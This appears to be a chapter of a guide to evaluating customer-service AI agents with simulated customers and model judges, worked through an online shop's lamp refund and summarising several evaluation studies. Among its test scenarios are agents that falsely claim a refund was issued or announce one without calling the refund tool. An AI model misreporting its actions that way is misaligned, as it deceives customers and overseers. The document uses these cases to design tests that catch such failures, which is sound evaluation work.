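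Chong and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the persona and the task instruction separately and combining them. They ran the same tasks with an expert and a non-expert customer. In its best trials, every model made less progress per turn with the non-expert. The choice of customer could also change which model came out ahead. On 37 ToolSandbox tasks with eight trials each, these are the shares that the models solved at least once:

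| Model | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 84% |
| Mistral Nemo | 84% | 92% |

These differences amount to two or three tasks, too few to establish that one model is better with beginners. But they show that a ranking based on one type of customer may not hold for another.

A customer can also change their mind or get a fact wrong. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Apple's extension of ToolSandbox to tasks with images, includes both cases. Agents scored highest on tasks where the user changed goals, because the criteria covered only what had to happen after the change. If the shop's customer first asks to return both items and then decides to keep the kettle, the criteria must still forbid a kettle refund, as the shop's criteria do.

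### An instruction for the lamp refund

The tester can now write the full instruction for order 1182:

| Part | Text for the model |
|---|---|
| Role | You are Tom Barker, a customer writing to an online shop's support agent. Write one short message at a time, in your own words. |
| Opening | Say that the lamp in order 1182 is the wrong colour and that you want your money back. Do not mention an amount or a card. |
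| Goal | You want a refund for the lamp on the card you paid with. You are keeping the kettle from the same order. |
| Known facts | The order arrived on 3 March. You ordered a white lamp and received a grey one. The lamp cost $25 and the kettle $40. The shop has two of your cards on file, and you paid with the older one. |
| Unknown facts | You do not know your card numbers, the shop's refund rules or anything else that is not written here. If the agent asks, say so. Never make up an answer. |
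| Releasing facts | Apart from the opening, give a fact only when the agent asks for it. |
| Agreeing | Say yes to $25 for the lamp, unless the agent names a different card. If the agent asks you to confirm a refund for the lamp without naming an amount, say yes and do not ask how much. |
| Refusing | Turn down any other amount, another card, store credit, a replacement, or a return of the kettle. Say what you want instead, but never state the correct amount. |
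| Giving up | If the agent says that a refund is impossible, accept this without asking why. If the agent asks the same question three times, or you have written ten messages, give up. |
| Manner | You are polite and brief. |
| Ending | After you agree, wait until the agent says that the refund has gone through or cannot go through. Then send a message containing only the word DONE. If you give up, send only GAVE UP. If you cannot continue because this instruction lacks something, send only MISSING. |

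Several of these rules stop the customer from doing the agent's job. A helpful customer would ask how much the refund will be, and the agent would then meet the fourth criterion only because it was asked. Likewise, in the version of the task that takes place on 20 April, the agent has to explain that the 30-day window has closed, so the customer mustn't ask for the reason. To test another persona, the tester changes only the "Manner" row.

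Before using the instruction, the tester should try it against a few scripted agents. One might offer $65, another might keep asking for a card number, and a third might falsely claim to have issued a refund. The customer should refuse the $65, say they don't know the card number, and believe the refund was issued.

### Finding out who failed

The tester can attribute a failed trial to the agent if an agent that made no mistakes would have passed with the same customer and tools.

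It helps to rule out impossible tasks in advance. Ma and colleagues gave a strong agent the expected final state, the success criteria and the list of tools for each task, and ran it with the simulated user. If even this agent failed, reviewers looked for a fault in the task. People also checked the tasks it passed, in case a solvable task didn't match what the user wanted. They repaired about 50 of the 300 tasks and removed 42.

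Other comparisons can narrow down the cause. In the telecom domain, Barres and colleagues tried removing the customer. They also tried keeping the customer and giving the agent the correct list of actions, so that it only had to guide the customer through them. For the refund, the tester could give the agent a note saying that the customer accepts $25 for the lamp on the original card. If the agent still pays the wrong amount, the conversation isn't the cause.

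For individual trials, the tester reads the trajectory alongside the customer's instruction:

| What happened | At fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer accepted $25, and the agent announced a refund without calling `issue_refund` | Agent | Count a failure |
| The agent offered $65, and the customer wrongly accepted | Agent, since a correct agent would not have made the offer | Count a failure and record the customer's error |
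| The customer sent DONE instead of answering the offer of $25 | Simulated user | Void the trial, repeat it, and revise the instruction if it happens often |
| The customer sent MISSING when the agent asked a reasonable question | Task | Add the fact and rerun the task for every version of the agent |
| The first `get_order` showed the lamp as already refunded | Environment | Fix the reset and rerun every trial it affected |

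Ma and colleagues automate part of this work with one judge for the agent and another for the simulated user. The user judge agreed with people 77% of the time. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers excluded the trials in which this judge had marked the simulated user as failing.

They also found that models with higher success rates tended to have better-behaved users (a correlation of 0.81), and took this as evidence that the simulation was reliable. It could equally mean that weak agents confuse their users, or that the judge blames the user whenever a conversation goes badly. In either case, excluding trials with a faulty user would remove more failures from a weak agent than from a strong one, making the weak agent look better than it is. As with cache misses, the tester should report the number of void trials for each version.

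Successful trials need checking too, because looking for the customer's errors only among the failures biases the score upward. Suppose 140 of 200 refund trials succeed, a score of 70%. The tester reads the 60 failures and voids 18 that the customer or the environment caused, which raises the score to 140/182, or 77%. The tester then reads the successes and finds 15 in which the customer named the correct amount before the agent did. Voiding those too lowers the score to 125/167, or 75%.

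## Checking simulated users against real people

Voiding trials removes a simulated customer's clearest mistakes, but a simulated customer that follows all its instructions can still be easier to serve than a real one. Testers can't see this by reading trajectories, so they need people to play the customer on the same tasks.

### The same agent with people and with models

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read the customer's instructions from a τ-bench task, chatted with the agent in that role and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 original tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, and τ-bench's usual comparison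 with the answer key determined whether it succeeded.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and with the easiest of them it reached 77.8%. The models also wrote differently from people:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
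| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", the lookup failed, and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Simulated customers like this are probably easier to serve, but the researchers didn't change one habit at a time to see which ones raise the agent's score.

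The 63.6% may itself be too high. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which a GPT-5 judge found that the person had played the role well and answered the survey seriously. This filter will have removed people who weren't trying, but probably also some of the confusion that real customers show. One of the researchers also graded 51 of the conversations and agreed with the judge on 43.

The researchers compared the 31 models using an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for how often the agent succeeds, and one for the survey ratings. To calculate a behaviour score, they doubled the smaller of two values and divided the result by the sum of both. For GPT-4o's politeness this is 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48 out of 100. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable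 models were not reliably more realistic. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

### Calibration error

The success part of the index is an expected calibration error, a measure that researchers first used to check predicted probabilities. Here it compares the agent's success with simulated customers and with people, separately for easy and hard tasks:

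calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

The sum runs over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. For each group b, n_b is the number of tasks, s_b is the success rate with simulated customers, and h_b is the success rate with people. N is the total number of tasks. Suppose the shop has 100 tasks:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Gap | Gap × share of tasks |
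|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 4 |
| Medium | 40 | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 6 |
| Easy | 40 | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 4 |

The calibration error is 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 points, or 0.14. The overall success rates, 64% and 58%, differ by only six points because the underestimate on hard tasks cancels part of the overestimate on the rest. The calibration error adds the absolute values of the gaps, so they don't cancel, but it also doesn't show whether the simulated customers are too easy or too difficult.

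Small samples of people differ by chance, so simulated users can't realistically be expected to reach a calibration error of zero. When Zhou and colleagues compared their groups of people with each other, the error was 0.081. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error, the lowest of the 31 models, but its overall index was only 60.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall index but an error of 0.119. A tester who cares about the agent's success rate would therefore choose a different model to simulate customers than a tester who wants realistic messages.

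### People in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. They first tested GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, using only simulated customers. It succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the score by almost nine points, more than many new versions of an agent gain.

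The human trials used 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The agent had completed the easiest tasks in all five simulated runs and failed the hardest in all five. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth. Each person completed four tasks.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50.0% of the time with simulated customers, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. Simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

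The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, average success is higher with simulated customers than with people, and the underestimates appear only when the researchers split the results by difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues also sorted tasks by the same simulated results that they then compared with people, which makes errors in both directions almost certain. If a task's simulated success rate is 0%, any success with a person counts as an underestimate, and if it is 100%, any failure with a person counts as an overestimate.

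Luck adds to this effect. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%), which makes the task look impossible when it isn't. Some of the measured error would therefore appear even if people and simulated customers behaved identically. The gap on the 60% tasks is better evidence because the error there could have been in either direction, but it comes from only three tasks. Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by sorting tasks according to the agent's average success with all 31 simulated users.

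The differences between groups of people were large:

| Participants | Age | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18 and over | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18 and over | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

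The agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, its success rate was 52.1% with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of the vernacular, though there were only 22 vernacular speakers in that age group. All the vernacular speakers in the study were Black and all the others were White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

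The higher calibration error for vernacular speakers partly reflects the larger gap between their average success rate and that of simulated customers. When difficulty levels are weighted equally, the calibration error is at least as large as this gap. Simulated customers averaged 50.0%, so the error must be at least about 10.6 points for a group that averaged 39.4%, compared with 0.6 points for speakers of Standard American English. A single simulated customer can't match both groups. The shop would see one score and have no sign that some of its customers get much worse service.

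Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched on difficulty:

| Who caused the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Simulated customers sometimes break their instructions, but here people caused a larger share of the failures, partly because they were playing a role. A participant who forgets that the character also wanted to exchange a garden hose causes the task to fail, whereas real customers know what they came for. Human trials of this kind may therefore make an agent look worse than it would with people who have a real problem to solve.

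### What the customers thought

Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task, then compared the answers with τ-bench's verdicts. Participants called the agent successful in 70.6% of the trials that τ-bench marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the trials it marked as passed. They were therefore about as likely to report success in a failed trial as in a passed one.

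This doesn't mean that τ-bench was wrong about 70.6% of the failures. The participants had no answer key, so someone whose agent chose the wrong payment card might have left satisfied. The study also used the original τ-bench tasks, many of which have faulty keys, so in those cases the person may well have been right. Some of the disagreement in the other direction comes from correct refusals. τ-bench had passed 81% of the trials in which people said the shop's policy had blocked their request. The database check and the customer's opinion measure different things, so a shop that needs both can't infer one from the other.

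A tester can't substitute a model's survey answers for people's. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, its ratings of how human-like the agent was were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-option scale, and its ratings for using the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a five-option scale. Its ratings of task success were slightly lower than people's, so a tester can't correct the model's ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from all of them.

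### Customers who lose interest

The participants in both studies had an assigned goal and a reason to finish, but real customers may stop replying. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a verified payment.

For the main experiment, Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half of them with parents who later paid, and stopped each one at up to three points. A model received the parent's profile and the real messages so far, and wrote the parent's next message. A judge then scored this message and the real one from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored only 0.09 higher than the real ones for parents who later paid, but 0.40 higher for those who never paid. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages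 and simulated ones in 13.5%. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much the service cost.

The error was largest when the agent was selling. After a sales pitch, 45% of the real parents and 75% of the simulated ones appeared to be considering a purchase. A company that tuned its agent on these simulated parents would end up with an agent that pitches too much.

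Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent. The average error over all parents fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but the error was now +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is too harsh, because even an ideal simulator would show this pattern. Two parents may have written the same messages, but only one will pay. The model can't predict which from the messages, so the best it can do is reproduce the mix of replies that such parents give. On average, these replies will be too keen for the parent who leaves and too reluctant for the one who pays. The instruction therefore seems to have worked well for the population as a whole. The evidence comes from one company, covers single messages rather than whole conversations, and relies on a judge that Chen checked against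 another model but not against people.

For the refund task, the tester wrote a rule that the simulated customer gives up after ten messages. A real customer who wants $25 back might leave after three. The shop can use its old support chats to see when people give up, then set the limit accordingly and vary it between trials.

### The right success rate for the wrong reasons

An agent may succeed equally often with people and with simulated customers but fail for different reasons. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) checked this in *CUEing User Simulators*, using 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. They ran simulated customers on the same tasks with the same agent. They then used a language model to attribute each failed conversation to the agent, the customer or the environment, based on categories they had refined by hand.

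They compared ways of giving the simulated customer a personality. One earlier method, RealUserSim, writes a detailed description of a user from a real conversation. Their own method, CUE, turns a conversation into a list of numbers that represents how the user behaves. A small model translates the numbers into instructions such as how much detail to give, and the program adds example messages from similar users. CUE can also generate new users by sampling new lists of numbers. These are the results for generated users, all in percentage points:

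| Model playing the customer | Personality | Gap in agent's success | Gap in share of failures caused by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Mini | None | 9 | 8 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | RealUserSim | 5 | 38 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | CUE | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | None | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | RealUserSim | 31 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | CUE | 12 | 6 |

With GPT 5.4 Mini, RealUserSim came closest to the real success rate but matched the real causes of failure least well. A shop that relied on it would get a nearly accurate score but work on the wrong problems. For example, if real refunds fail because the agent picks the wrong card, but simulated ones fail because the customer won't give an order number, improving card selection will hardly change the simulated score.

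CUE helped with Gemini but not with GPT 5.4 Mini. With a small Llama model, it widened the gap in success to 32 points, from 21 with no personality. Realistic behaviour also did not guarantee realistic results. With Gemini, another method, PPol, had the best score for natural behaviour but missed the real success rate by 34 points. Its developers had optimised it for the same features that the behaviour score measures.

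CUE was only moderately good at predicting whether a particular conversation would succeed when it imitated the person from that conversation, scoring 0.62 at best, where 1 is perfect. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable because the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

### Whether realism scores detect bad simulated users

All these studies score simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad simulated users get bad scores. They planted ten faults, such as telling simulated users to approve broken work, favour one agent, pursue a different goal, stop early or reveal everything at the start. They then checked whether existing sets of measures gave these users lower scores than unaltered ones.

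Three existing sets detected five or six of the ten faults. The behaviour measures from the 451-person study, adapted to these conversations, detected none. No existing set detected simulated users that favoured one agent, the fault most likely to make a tester choose the wrong version. On one set, even the best measure almost always gave users that approved broken work a higher score than normal ones. Stopping early could also improve a score, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real people and stopping early reduced that difference.

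The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers also chose those faults, so the older measures' low scores are more informative than their perfect score. The sessions also differ from customer service because people were building websites, games and documents with an agent.

The team then scored six simulated users on 351 real sessions, partly on whether each would rank nine agents in the same order as real users did. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The simulated user with the highest tau, 0.67, came from an earlier benchmark, SimulatorArena. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so it ordered about 30 correctly and 6 incorrectly. The simulated user with the best overall score, one of the team's own, reached 0.44, or about 26 correct and 10 incorrect. The same judge inferred satisfaction from both the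 real and the simulated messages, so any bias in the judge could make the agreement look better than it is.

A ranking of agents can go wrong when a simulated user gives unequal results the same praise. In one example, a user asked two agents for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One delivered the image files, and the other only wrote text prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

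### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

The obvious remedy is to describe real behaviour in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors, then tested it on 50 tasks:

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
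| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Overall index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The model became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it now expressed too much uncertainty, where the earlier level had been about right, and it showed less emotion despite instructions to show more. The agent's success rate also moved further from its rate with real people. Because the prompt contained several requests, it is impossible to tell which of them caused these problems.

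A narrower change also had mixed effects. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite words at most once or twice in a conversation, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical name and a home city in one of the other countries reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. With 18 tasks and five runs each, some of these shifts may be noise.

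Training a model on real conversations has not solved the problem either. The 451-person study included four small models trained to talk like people. They scored 46.9 to 67.2 on the index, below the best general-purpose models. One sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the support agent. Agents did worse with all four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. On the 351 real sessions, a newer trained model, MIMESIS-9B, came last of the six.

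Other teams report better results on narrower measures. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, trained a user simulator on about 72,000 real marketing calls from the finance industry. It sounded more natural than the alternatives and kept more closely to its assigned profile. Training rewarded both qualities, so these improvements were to be expected. Agents also scored lowest with this simulator on unusual requests, but being difficult to serve doesn't necessarily make it realistic.

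Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, improved the description given to the simulated user without changing the model that plays it. One model writes a description from a real conversation, another plays the user from that description, and a judge explains how the simulated conversation differs from the real one. The first model then revises the description. One round raised the judge's rating from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10. The team also trained a small model to write descriptions without this feedback, and they worked better than GPT-5.5's. A shop could use the same process on its old support chats. However, the rating measures how similar the behaviour is, and the CUE results show that similar behaviour can come with very different outcomes.

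The most direct test of a trained simulated user is in *USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). A large Asian shopping platform had run an A/B test of two methods for ranking products, and *USERARENA* repeated the comparison with shoppers simulated by eight models. All eight got the direction of the change in clicks right, but their estimates of its size ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the real change. The large general-purpose models GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna overestimated it, at 1.576 and 2.154 times.

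The paper's own model came closest, at 0.713 times. During training, it writes its own response to a real shopping page, and a teacher model shows it which words would have been more likely. The teacher has also seen a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole visit, so the trained model learns to account for goals beyond the next click without being given the answer. The result is encouraging, but the test covers only one pair of ranking methods and shoppers who click rather than chat, so it is far from proof that simulated users predict the direction of every change.

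### A procedure for the shop

The shop doesn't need people for every test. What it needs depends on the claim it wants to make:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The new version no longer refunds the kettle in a known case | Simulation alone |
| Version B is far better than version A | Simulation, if the result holds with several models playing the customer |
| Version B is slightly better than version A | People or an A/B test |
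| The agent handles 80% of refunds correctly | People |
| The agent works equally well for all customers | People from each group |
| Customers are satisfied | Real customers |

Simulation is most useful for narrowing the choices. If the shop has ten versions of the agent, it can run them all with simulated customers from two or three model families, discard those that do badly with every family, and test the best two with real people.

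Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller set of tasks for the human trials that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. The shop could choose it as follows:

1. Sort all tasks by type, such as refunds, exchanges and requests that the agent must refuse. Within each type, sort them by difficulty, using the average success with several simulated customers.
2. Draw tasks at random from each combination, for example 24 tasks out of 200. Choosing them by hand would favour cases that the tester already understands.
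3. Run the simulated customers on these tasks again. The comparison with people should use the new runs, because the runs that sorted the tasks would exaggerate the errors at both ends.
4. Recruit people who resemble the shop's customers in age, dialect and experience with chatbots. Assign them at random to the two versions of the agent, in a sandbox, without saying which is which.
5. Give them the facts of the case but no suggested wording, and let them stop whenever they like.

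Five people per task and version would make 240 conversations. If the shop uses some human conversations to improve the simulated customer, it needs different people and tasks for the final check. Otherwise the simulated customer may match only those conversations.

The subset will usually contain a larger share of hard tasks than the full set, so the shop has to weight the results. Suppose half of the tasks in the subset are hard, but only 20% of those in the full set are. If the agent succeeds with people on 45% of the hard tasks and 75% of the others, its unweighted success rate is 60%. The weighted rate is 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 75% = 69%.

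The report should include the name and full prompt of the model that played the customer, since either the model or the prompt can move the score by several points. For both real and simulated customers, it should give the success rate on the same tasks, split by difficulty and customer group, and the share of failures that the customer caused. It should also give the error between two groups of people, because the calibration error means little without that comparison. The shop should state how many human conversations it excluded and why, and give the results with and without them.

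Suppose the new version succeeds with 80% of simulated customers, up from 74%, and with 66% of real people, up from 63%. The shop should quote 66% as its estimate for customers. With 120 human conversations per version, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the human trial neither confirms nor contradicts the improvement seen with simulated customers.

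## Calibrating a judge against human graders

Even when real people play the customer, the tester still needs a reliable way to grade the conversations. For the lamp refund, three of the six required criteria depend on a judge, so the judge's mistakes affect the agent's score. To measure these mistakes, the tester has people grade some of the same trajectories, which form the calibration set.

### Building the calibration set

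The trajectories should vary as much as those the judge will grade later. The shop's tester takes some from each version of the agent, including a weak one, and covers refunds, exchanges and requests that the agent must refuse. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, 200 random trajectories will contain only about ten failures, too few to estimate how often the judge catches one. The tester can find more in the weak version's runs or among trials in which the customer gave up. Picking trajectories because the judge marked them as failures would distort the result, since the set would contain too many good ones that the judge had marked wrongly.

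At least two people should then grade every trajectory without knowing which version of the agent produced it or what the judge and the other graders decided. They should work from the same material as the judge. If they could also look inside the payment system, for example, a disagreement might only mean that the judge lacked information. For MM-ToolSandBox, Ma and colleagues gave three annotators the judge's instructions, the success criteria and a list of database changes.

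For each criterion, the graders record a verdict and the message or tool response that decided it. The tester saves these verdicts to measure how often the graders agree before resolving any disagreements by majority vote or discussion. Ma and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts. Discussion takes longer but shows why the graders disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used discussion for 931 trajectories of agents operating phones.

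Suppose the shop has 300 graded trajectories. The tester uses 100 of them to improve the judge and sets 200 aside. All trajectories of one task go into the same part. Otherwise, the tester might fit the judge's instructions to the lamp refund and then test them on more lamp refunds. The tester runs the judge on the 100, reads each disagreement and revises the instructions. For example, if the judge passed an agent that wrote "I'll refund your lamp" without naming an amount, the tester adds that the agent must state the amount. The judge then grades the 200 once, and the tester reports that result. If the tester revises the judge again after seeing the result, the next measurement needs new trajectories.

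Choosing between several judges also counts as revision. Wang and colleagues picked the judge that did best out of 30 on five benchmarks and tested it on a sixth, repeating this with each benchmark left out in turn. The chosen judge ranked anywhere from first to ninth on the left-out benchmark and was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge there.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

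These are the verdicts on the 200 trajectories, counting a trajectory as passed if it meets all the required criteria:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| People fail | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of good trials that the judge passes, 108/120 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of bad trials that it fails, 60/80 = 0.75. The judge and the human graders agree on 168 of the 200 trials, or 84%.

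Some of that agreement would occur by luck. People pass 60% of the trajectories and the judge passes 64%. If the judge handed out its passes at random, both would pass a trajectory 0.60 × 0.64 = 38.4% of the time, and both would fail it 0.40 × 0.36 = 14.4% of the time, for a total of 52.8%. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond this level with the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.66

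All these figures are estimates. With only 80 bad trajectories, the judge's true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 83%. Halving that range would take about four times as many bad trajectories. Sensitivity and specificity are the most useful figures to keep, because the tester can later use them to correct the agent's score.

### Why agreement alone misleads

Suppose the shop improves its agent until 90% of trials succeed, and the judge stays the same. Of 200 trials, 180 are now good and 20 bad. The judge passes 162 of the good ones and fails 15 of the bad ones, so it agrees with people on 177. A useless judge that passes everything would agree on 180:

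| Judge | Trials that succeed | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's judge | 60% | 84% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| The shop's judge | 90% | 88.5% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Passes everything | 90% | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Kappa reveals the useless judge, but it also falls from 0.66 to 0.50 when the agent improves and the judge stays the same. Two kappas are therefore hard to compare unless the success rates are similar. The judge's fail verdicts are also less reliable for the improved agent, since 18 of the 33 trials the judge now fails are good.

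Ma and colleagues ran into this problem with the judge that checks their simulated user. It agreed with the human annotator 77% of the time, but its kappa was 0.14. The annotator had passed 90 of the 100 simulated users, so a judge that passed all of them would have agreed 90% of the time. Their judge caught only four of the ten the annotator had failed.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids the problem. It is 0.825 for the shop's judge in both rows of the table and 0.5 for a judge that passes everything. Wang and colleagues found that, across their 30 judges, balanced accuracy was a good predictor of how well a judge ranked agents and estimated their success rates. They found no relation between how well a judge ranked agents and the share of its passes that people confirmed.

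### Human agreement as a ceiling

Human graders don't always agree about the same trajectory, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with an individual grader. In the MM-ToolSandBox study, pairs of annotators agreed on 89% of 100 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.78. The judge agreed with the annotators' majority verdict on 86%, with a kappa of 0.71, which Ma and colleagues describe as close to the human ceiling.

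This comparison favors the judge, because a majority verdict contains fewer mistakes than one person's. With three graders, 89% agreement between pairs means that they split two to one on about 16 trajectories. Each grader was therefore in the minority about five times on average, and agreed with the majority on about 95% of trajectories. That figure is slightly inflated, because each grader's own vote helps decide the majority. It is fairer to compare the judge with each grader separately. If it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other, it does as well as another human grader would.

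### How well judges do now

Ma and colleagues tested four judges on the same 100 trajectories, which came from five agent configurations. People passed 44 of them.

| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Trajectories passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 46 |
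| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 28 |

The first two have nearly the same kappa, but Qwen passes too many trajectories and Claude fails too many. Ma and colleagues chose Claude because it wrongly passed only 2 of the 56 bad trajectories, and they treat their published scores as lower bounds. At these error rates, the scores are lower bounds only for agents that truly succeed more than about 12% of the time, because below that Claude's wrong passes outnumber its wrong failures.

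A panel of judges did somewhat better on ride-hailing tasks. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Didi, used three judges that weren't among the models under test. Each judge graded a trajectory three times and went with the majority, and the trial passed if at least two judges passed it. An annotator who didn't know the panel's verdicts regraded 75 trajectories and agreed with the panel on 90.7% of them (kappa 0.81).

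The annotator agreed with 57 of the panel's 61 unanimous verdicts (93.4%) and 11 of its 14 split verdicts (78.6%). With so few verdicts, the difference could be chance. A team could have people review the split verdicts, but reviewing only those would have missed four of the panel's seven errors.

The panel made all seven of its errors on trajectories from the weaker half of the 24 models, and none on 30 trajectories from the stronger half. A tester who calibrates on one good agent may therefore overrate the judge. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of iPhone tasks, reports 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.77, but all 128 trajectories in that check came from Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge then scored six models.

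In the largest of these comparisons, Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Their own simple judge, which reads the request, the agent's actions and up to 48 reduced screenshots, was the most accurate method with three of the five models. With GPT-5-mini, it was about as accurate as the most elaborate of the other methods (90.8% against 90.6%) and used 3,500 tokens per trajectory instead of 21,900. Switching models within the same method changed accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points.

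A model trained specifically as a judge, using web tasks, was less accurate on the phone trajectories than all 30 of these judges.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

The shop's tester has an answer key and could show it to the judge. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested whether this helps. Five models planned tool calls for 3,808 synthetic business tasks, each worded in an easy, a medium and a hard way. Six judges scored the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. A program scored the same plans against the reference answer. The table shows how closely the judges' scores matched the program's, averaged over the five models:

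| Judge | Easy, without / with reference | Hard, without / with reference |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91% / 92% | 78% / 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% / 91% | 78% / 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% / 87% | 78% / 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% / 88% | 80% / 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% / 90% | 79% / 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% / 85% | 79% / 78% |

Without a reference, the judges were almost equally good, although they ranged from a small open model to some of the largest commercial ones. Most did better on hard requests when given a reference, but four of the six did worse on easy ones.

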